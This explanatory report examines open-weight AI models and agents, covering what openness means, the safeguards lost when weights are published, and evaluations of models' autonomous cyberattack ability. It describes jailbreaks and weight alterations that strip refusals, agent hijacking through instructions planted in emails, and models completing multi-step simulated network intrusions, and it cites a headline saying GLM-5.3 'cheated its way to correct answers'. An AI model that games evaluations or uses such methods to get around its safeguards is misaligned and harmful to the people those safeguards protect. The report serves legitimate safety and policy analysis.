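# Open source AI in the safety, security and governance debates about AI agents

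## What is open about an open source AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human input. An agent can search for a flight to Lisbon, compare prices and pay, whereas a chatbot might only describe the flights. Developers assemble agents from separate parts: the model, the program that runs it, add-ons that connect it to services such as mail or payment, websites that distribute these pieces, and a computer. Each part can be open, meaning outsiders can obtain, examine and change it, or closed, meaning they can use it only on its owner's terms. "Open source agent" therefore covers very different arrangements. Which parts are open affects who can check what the agent does, who can alter it and who can stop it.

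### One task and the parts behind it

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it its task and permissions. An operator might ask her agent to find a conference invitation in her inbox and book a flight for under 300 euros. The agent framework, or harness, is the program that puts together a text containing her request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model continues that text with a command, for instance to search the mailbox for "invitation". The framework carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The cycle repeats, through flight search and payment, until the model produces a closing message instead of a command.

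CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the core of a model as its weights, billions of numbers set during training that represent what the model has learned. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and train them further. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers reach it through an API, a connection between programs. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper that "you just get to take home". Having the weights still gives an operator less insight than she would have with ordinary software. If the agent keeps booking night flights, she can retrain the model and run experiments on its internals, but she cannot look up the rule behind a booking, because the weights contain no written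 instructions.

Someone other than the operator can also shut off a closed model. On 12 June 2026 an American export order obliged Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), which draws on a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. A travel agent built on that model would have stopped working the same day, while one that ran downloaded weights on the operator's own machine would have kept working.

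Much of the practical control over an agent lies in its framework. According to @IT, the framework consists of orchestration, tools, memory, permissions and a sandbox (an isolated space where commands run). These components determine what the model can see, remember and do, and Mozilla reports that changing the framework can affect performance more than changing the model. If the framework is open, the operator can read the code that governs payments and rewrite it so that every purchase over 50 euros needs her approval, whereas a closed framework limits her to the settings the vendor provides. Goose, which the payments company Block developed, is an open framework, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a closed one.

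An extension gives the agent a new ability. It may be a small program that searches a mailbox, or a "skill", which may be little more than written instructions for filling in an expense form. The operator can read an open extension before she installs it, and she can remove it afterwards. She often cannot inspect the service behind it. An open flight-booking tool, for example, may only forward her request to an airline's private system. The company that runs the service can also bar her agent from using it. eBay has banned automated shopping by agents, as Carter and Hermansen note in *Open Source and the Future of AI* (2026), a Linux Foundation report on a meeting of industry and open source leaders.

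The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives frameworks and extensions a common way to connect. Anthropic created it, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now hosts it. A company or a volunteer writes a program called an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with a name, a plain-language description and the expected input for each. The framework fetches the list and adds it to the text it sends to the model. When the model produces a call such as "search flights, Vienna to Lisbon, 12 May", the framework passes it to the server in the standard format and gets the result back. Anyone may read the standard and build to it without permission, but the server itself need not be open. An airline, for example, can run a server with secret code on its own machines.

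Operators get weights and extensions from hubs. Hugging Face, the best-known hub for models, holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey. An open hub lets the public upload files as well as download them. Its owner can take a file down, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

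The last component is the computer, and permission to run a model doesn't guarantee access to hardware that can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on the index used, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Many operators therefore rent access to open weights from a hosting company, which can log requests, filter them or end the service, much as the developer of a closed model can.

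Those who run the weights themselves take on the host's duties, which include infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and compliance, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. They also become responsible for safeguards. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that when the French company Mistral opened the weights of its Mistral Large 4, it warned that the protections on its own API do not carry over to self-hosted copies.

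### Open parts in closed agents, and the reverse

Developers combine these parts freely. The Chinese company Z.ai ran every evaluation of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, according to *GLM-5.3*, the Italian firm noze's reading of the release documents. The published scores therefore measure the open model combined with a closed American framework, and the same weights may score differently in another framework.

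The reverse arrangement, in which Goose sends its requests to a closed model, is just as easy to set up. The operator can then read all the code of the program that handles her mail, but she can't inspect the model that interprets it. What an "open" agent allows therefore depends on which of its parts are open. In a survey of developers who were adding AI features to applications, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 50% used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones.

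### Open weights and open source

Even for the model alone, "open" has a loose and a strict sense. In everyday use, people call any downloadable model open source. The strict sense comes from the AI definition published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. Under it, users must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. So that users can exercise these freedoms, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OSI applies the same conditions to anything described as "open source weights", so releasing the weights alone does not qualify, no matter how permissive the licence.

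OSI does not require developers to publish all their training data. They must share what they legally can, say where to find or buy data available elsewhere, and describe in detail any data that nobody may share, such as medical records. This was the most contested point in the drafting. Some people in the movement think full access should be required, because without it outsiders cannot reproduce a model or fully examine it for security. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* replies that this rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data and exclude it from fields like medicine. OSI also denies that training data is equivalent to source code. All Things Open, a publisher on open source, makes the same distinction because source code gives explicit instructions, whereas data influences a model through patterns.

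The reply is more convincing about modifying an agent than about inspecting it. If the travel agent favours one airline, its operator can use the weights and the training code to train the bias away. But to find out whether advertising in the training text caused the bias, she needs the training data, or at least a very good account of it.

Few developers come near either standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the information about training data that OSI asks for. Volunteers who tried out OSI's definition passed a handful of models, mostly from research groups, including EleutherAI's Pythia and AI2's OLMo. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. A Swiss public consortium showed that full openness is possible at national scale by training a model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and training code. Tech.eu's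 *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls this unusual.

OSI's definition of open source AI requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose, so a system whose licence forbids harmful uses does not qualify. OSI treats responsible use as a matter for regulation and other rules.

### Who publishes open weights

In late 2026, the strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu's summary of Mozilla's findings. Licences range from the MIT licence, a short text that allows almost any use, to custom terms aimed at large competitors. Under Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, a company that sells access to models and has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. According to noze, this clause keeps the licence outside OSI's definition of open source, though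 the licence works like MIT's for nearly everyone else.

Moonshot sets its thresholds much lower. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a business that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name.

The table lists one open-weight release, in some cases an older one, from each of seven prominent developers. Two entries use the access categories of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities.

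| Developer | Open-weight model | Weights public | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | Own licence, close to MIT; the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under MIT |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Own licence, with conditions for large businesses |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Unrestricted, per Epoch AI |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.5 | By June 2026 | Open weights, per @IT |
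| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | By 1 November 2026 | Open weights; the separate Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence with a revenue carve-out, per Tech.eu |
| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Meta's own licence |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | Unrestricted, per Epoch AI |

OpenAI and Meta publish some models but keep their most capable ones closed. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through an API.

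### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was around three months. The newest general figure is from Hugging Face's survey of 30 November 2026, which put the lag at two to five months on a composite ranking, according to 凤凰网. That range includes Epoch AI's four-month average and gives no clear sign that the gap has closed since the spring.

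The measured gap between open and closed models depends more on the choice of tests than on the choice of month. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones, probably because their developers train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests. The private figure may overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosts whose faults can lower the scores. Even so, it is probably the better guide for an operator whose task doesn't resemble any published benchmark.

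Measuring the lag in months can also obscure the current gap in performance. On 17 June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, as yaroslavvb points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

The shortfall also varies by skill. In a test of finding several facts in a text of about a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, according to Mozilla. An agent needs this kind of skill to search years of correspondence. But on a test of command-line work, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

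### Marginal risk

Arguments about whether to publish a model usually depend on marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Considering only this added risk avoids blaming a model for help that a search engine already gives. Assessing it requires choosing what to compare the release with, and the result can change with that choice.

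How much GLM-5.3 added depends on which models it is compared with. According to noze, it more than tripled the score of GLM-5.2, the company's previous open model, on tests of exploiting software flaws. It added much less compared with closed models, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates had reached the same level of cyber skill six to seven months earlier. But that comparison assumes that a criminal could have used the closed models just as freely. Their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did after it found users whose work could have supported biological weapons development, CBS News reports.

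Rival developers complicate the comparison further. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* observes that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If a rival is about to publish something similar, holding a model back only delays public access to such a model until the rival's release. But if every developer compares its release with the last one, the added risk can look small each time while the total grows, and nobody can restore the old baseline by recalling weights that are already public.

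For agents, the comparison should also include the framework. A model that fails at a long task in one framework may complete it in another with better memory and tools. If Mozilla is right that the surrounding software can matter more than the model, a new open framework that runs year-old weights could add more risk than new weights would.

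## What control is lost when model weights are published?

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer or a licensed host controls. The developer can so log what customers do, screen requests with a separate program called a classifier, close an abuser's account, fix reported weaknesses and take the model offline. These are safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse, whether the developer trains them into the weights or a host applies them from outside. People who download the weights get only the safeguards trained into them.

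The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the loss of the outside safeguards permanent, because people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Some control can survive for a while, depending on who runs the published weights.

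| Control | Closed model on its developer's service | Open weights on a third party's service | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes, if the host chooses to | No |
| Request filters | Yes | Yes, if the host adds them | Only filters the user installs, and can remove |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes, but the user can move to another host or download the weights | No |
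| Later fixes | Yes, for all users at once | The host can install a corrected version, but the developer usually can't make it | Only if the user installs them; the old version keeps working |
| Withdrawal | Yes | The host can stop offering the model, but other hosts can carry on | No |

Monitoring matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because a break-in may be visible only in the sequence of the agent's actions. Each action, such as scanning a network, reading a settings file or writing a short program, is routine for a system administrator. Whoever hosts the model is well placed to notice the sequence, because the software running the agent sends the model a record of the task so far at every step. When the model runs on the operator's own machine, only the operator sees that record.

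The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse images online, has observed that people who generate such images prefer open models because the software works offline on their own devices, with little chance that anyone will moderate or detect what they make. Stephen Casper cites this observation in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk he gave in late 2025.

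The same permanence benefits honest users. AISI lists as one advantage of open weights that they give people a dependable base, which no provider can change or shut off the way Anthropic had to shut off Claude Fable 5. A developer that keeps the power to withdraw a model from criminals also keeps the power to withdraw it from everyone else.

### The hosts in between

The middle column of the table matters because the cost of hardware leads many users of the largest open models to rely on hosting companies, which could still apply checks. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and even when compressed to one byte per parameter, the weights alone need some 750 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that copies stripped of their refusals also need enormous computing power to run at a workable speed.

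The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is aimed at such hosts and applies above $10 billion in revenue. According to noze, the revenue of affiliated companies counts towards that threshold, and Z.ai alone decides what the review covers and how it works. noze also says the rule exempts companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product for end users, and those that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts.

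The condition could give Z.ai some say over the biggest cloud companies, which can serve a great many users. But a smaller host can offer GLM-5.3 without any filter and stay within the licence. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition, and noze counted 441,348 downloads of it by 2 September 2026, compared with 94,403 of the full model. Z.ai can also enforce a licence only through the courts, so the licence does little against a host that Z.ai can't identify or sue.

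Hosts provide less control than the hardware figures suggest, for two other reasons. First, a user can rent bare servers from a cloud company and install the weights herself. The company then supplies the machines but, unlike a model host, doesn't process her requests. Second, volunteers compress models quickly. Within about a week of GLM-5.3's release, noze found several compressed versions on Hugging Face, one with more than 74,000 downloads. This let the model run on hardware that a laboratory could afford. Compression usually reduces quality somewhat, but it lets more people run a model without a host.

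### How trained-in refusals hold up

Refusal training is the main safeguard that remains in a model after its weights are published. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it is likely to refuse similar requests. The model usually still has the ability to carry them out.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, tested how well this worked in GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports sharply different results from two cyber tests. One used 30 single requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in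 its answers.

In the other test, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on ten tasks that required it to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Each task allowed up to 300 turns, and GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when nothing in the request sounds malicious.

Ten tasks are a small sample, and a refusal wouldn't always have been the right response. Security testers write exploits to prove that a flaw needs fixing, and their requests may look the same as a thief's. The developer of a closed model can ask customers who they are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A model on a private machine receives only the text that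 users type, and any user can falsely claim to work for a security firm.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

CAISI's comparison also mixes the effects of refusal training and outside filters. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outside filters switched on, as they are for the public. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, where the model relied on its trained-in refusals. The comparison fairly reflects what a user of each model would face, but it doesn't show which model has better refusal training. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own service or any outside host, and it warns that safeguard results there could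 differ.

It also describes its figures as a lower bound on misuse, because its testers only wrote prompts and never altered the weights. AISI met little more resistance in its own cyber tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past those refusals with little effort.

Anthropic's researchers altered the GLM-5.3 model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

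ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains that the range covers three separate conditions. With the weights unchanged, a deceptive prompt led the model to take part in harmful work in 64% of cases, and another method did so in 92%. The 100% figure comes from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals, so it doesn't apply to GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it.

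Making that copy took about 2,200 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and about $4,400 of computing. On three standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of the time. Tom's Hardware reports an overall refusal rate of 6%, and 14% for an altered GLM-5.3-Flash. The unaltered GLM-5.3 had refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. According to ITmedia, the altered model still scored as well as the original on scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some of the cyber tests.

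Only one person has to pay the $4,400, because once somebody uploads an altered copy, everyone else can download it for free. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "uncensored" and "abliterated", labels that people give to models they have altered to stop refusing requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, has hundreds of such versions, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a Centre for Future Generations essay by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel.

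Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are unsafe. That interest is a stronger reason for caution about the comparison to Claude than about the result on altered weights. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the alteration, and the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face suggest the result would hold. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Claude, because its weights are private. In that respect, Claude's advantage comes from access control and is not evidence of how deeply its refusals are trained.

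Trained-in protection is more likely to last when the person running the model wants it. One example is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow instructions placed in material it reads, such as an email. An operator has no reason to remove this protection from her own agent, unlike a criminal who wants to remove a model's refusals. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with mail, calendar and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the closed American ones.

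### Attempts to make safeguards last

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that keep working when an attacker has the weights. They usually test these safeguards by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on a small set of examples chosen to bring back the harmful behaviour. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly, and an attack that needs more steps requires more computing, data and skill.

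In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training text before training begins, so the model never learns it. An attacker who wants to restore that knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it, whereas a model that refuses still has the knowledge in its weights. Casper took part in a study by the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford that removed much of the text related to biological hazards from the training data. The resulting models resisted tampering about ten times better than models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training.

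Casper calls this a proof of concept. A filter for trillions of words has to catch nearly all the dangerous text without removing much harmless biology text, and nobody can yet predict well how particular training text affects what a model can do. Agents add another difficulty, because a model that never learned a procedure may still be able to follow one that its operator pastes in or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already know where to find such procedures.

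Filtering training data suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. A model can be excellent at writing software or summarising contracts without being trained on text about making pathogens more dangerous. Offensive cyber skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. To repair a flaw in a program, a model must understand how the program can fail, which is also most of what it needs to know to attack it. A model trained without any text on how software breaks would probably be a poor programmer.

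Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, write that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, in which the model practised in longer and more varied task environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the article says that the company did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them. The episode shows that a model can acquire much of this skill through practice after the base model is finished, when filtering the original training text no longer helps. It doesn't prove that ordinary coding practice would have had the same effect, because Z.ai included security tasks. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also train the model further in this way, if they can afford it.

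Tamper-resistant training leaves the data unchanged but trains the model so that later attempts to restore harmful behaviour fail or take much longer. Results have been poor. Casper, who works on these methods, says the best of them usually withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. This protection delays an attacker only briefly, though he thinks better designs are possible.

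A related approach, machine unlearning, tries to erase chosen knowledge from a trained model. Petropoulos and colleagues note that critics fault both unlearning and tamper-resistant designs for weakening useful abilities or failing against a determined attacker, but they consider it far too early to dismiss these methods and call for more investment.

Modular training, which AE Studio and Anthropic have explored, is meant to confine a chosen kind of knowledge to a separable part of the network. A developer could then leave that part out of the published weights and offer the complete model only to approved users. If the separation worked, a downloaded copy would have no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock, and biologists with a legitimate need could still use the complete model. The approach depends on how cleanly the knowledge separates. Cyber skills are a problem here, as they are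 for filtering, because a module that held everything useful for attacks would also hold much of what makes the model a good programmer. An attacker could also try to teach the missing knowledge to the published part.

Casper describes another way to limit a release, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and runs the rest on its own servers. Every request then has to pass through the developer, which could monitor or block it. But users would be unable to run the model offline or after the developer shut down, and Casper says researchers have yet to make such arrangements secure, efficient and competitive.

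In mid-2026 AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Filtering is the most promising of these methods for biology on present evidence. None of them has shown a comparable result for cyber skills, so developers are left to choose when to release the weights and to whom.

### Z.ai's short delay

Staged release means giving a model first to selected users and publishing its weights only after a period of testing. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime it would test and strengthen its controls and give access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights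 appeared on 25 August, which noze notes was three days early.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

A delay like this can do some good. The partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software while few outsiders had access to it. Z.ai could watch how skilled people used the model and improve its refusals, and it could have decided not to publish if the tests had gone badly. That last option is the most valuable because Z.ai loses it once the weights are released.

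Eleven days is very little time for a team that finds a serious flaw to write and test a fix, and then for thousands of organisations to install it. Anthropic gave vetted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview and had still not made it generally available months later. In that time, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Most of the protections Z.ai described also could not outlast the delay in publishing the weights. According to Baptista and Chen, the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. It can enforce that rule on its own service, but it can't check the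 identity of someone who runs the weights on their own hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with the permanent registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic published its tests of the released model five weeks after the weights came out. The refusals were easy to bypass even in unaltered copies, so whatever Z.ai did to strengthen them was not enough. Anthropic did not compare the released weights with the version from before the delay, so its tests can't show whether the delay improved the refusals. Z.ai could no longer repair the copies in circulation when the tests were published. Hugging Face's listing for the model recorded 442,064 downloads in September, and anyone could download the files without approval.

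A developer can learn more from a delay if it attacks its own model as others will after release. Casper argues that a realistic test of an open-weight model must give testers access to the weights, and says few developers do this. OpenAI did so in 2025, when, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, it postponed gpt-oss for extra safety testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that the model was no more dangerous than those already available, an argument from marginal risk.

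Petropoulos and colleagues say that approach seems sensible but object that OpenAI set its own standard without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The essay instead proposes common tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. For the most dangerous models, only verified users could obtain the weights, and only for approved purposes. Test results would determine whether and when a developer published the weights. Z.ai, by contrast, had announced its approximate release date before the tests were finished.

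## How well can open-weight models carry out cyberattacks on their own?

Getting past a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model can then carry out the attack. An intruder breaking into a company usually gains a foothold, often through a flaw in a program that faces the internet, then explores the network, steals passwords, moves to other machines and copies or destroys data. Testers measure a model's ability with short tasks that each need one skill, and with simulated networks in which the model has to link many steps. In both, the model works "on its own" in the sense that a person sets the target and then gives no further help.

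### AISI's tasks and simulated network

AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models can hack in July 2026. It gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

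AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding closed models that scored about equally well and counting the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts inside the network, so it does not have to break in. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

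AISI estimates from these results that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's lag on The Last Ones must be longer than seven months, because it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the strongest of its time at cyberattacks. The evidence that the lag has narrowed since 2025 also comes from only two recent models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

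The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help if failure is partly bad luck but very little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. It is fairer to compare each pair of models only on tasks that both solved on every attempt. By that measure, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI didn't run the open models on their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

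### CAISI on GLM-5.2

CAISI found almost the same lag using different tests, in an assessment dated 8 July that NIST (2026) released on 17 July. Its main cyber test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible achievements, ranging from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. The score is the share of all available achievements that the model reaches.

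On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On a second benchmark, of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI estimated from a partial run that V4-Pro would solve 32%. For these tests, unlike its tests of safeguards, CAISI ran the closed models without their outside filters so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

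CAISI then combined these results with older benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI's results on short tasks had pointed to the same closed model. Because the two institutes used different material, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

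ExploitBench shows the model the patch, so it tests how well the model can attack a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed. That ability endangers anyone who installs updates late, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can discover an unknown flaw. Models also often succeed through a bug other than the intended one. According to noze, the share of results that used the intended bug ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%.

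### Kimi K3 and one complete attack

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had scored slightly lower in CAISI's own assessment. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 had never achieved it either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

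On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed them all, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone directs it and gives it access.

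One success in ten runs is a very rough guide to the model's true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, and each run were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one complete success. The nine failures in the simulation had no consequence beyond the tokens they used, but in a real network each one could alert the victim.

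The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. In a 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

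The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 was clearly better at long attacks than GLM-5.2. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once each, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, but this does not show how reliably it could repeat them. In those three, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, opened alternative routes through the network and coordinated work on several machines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

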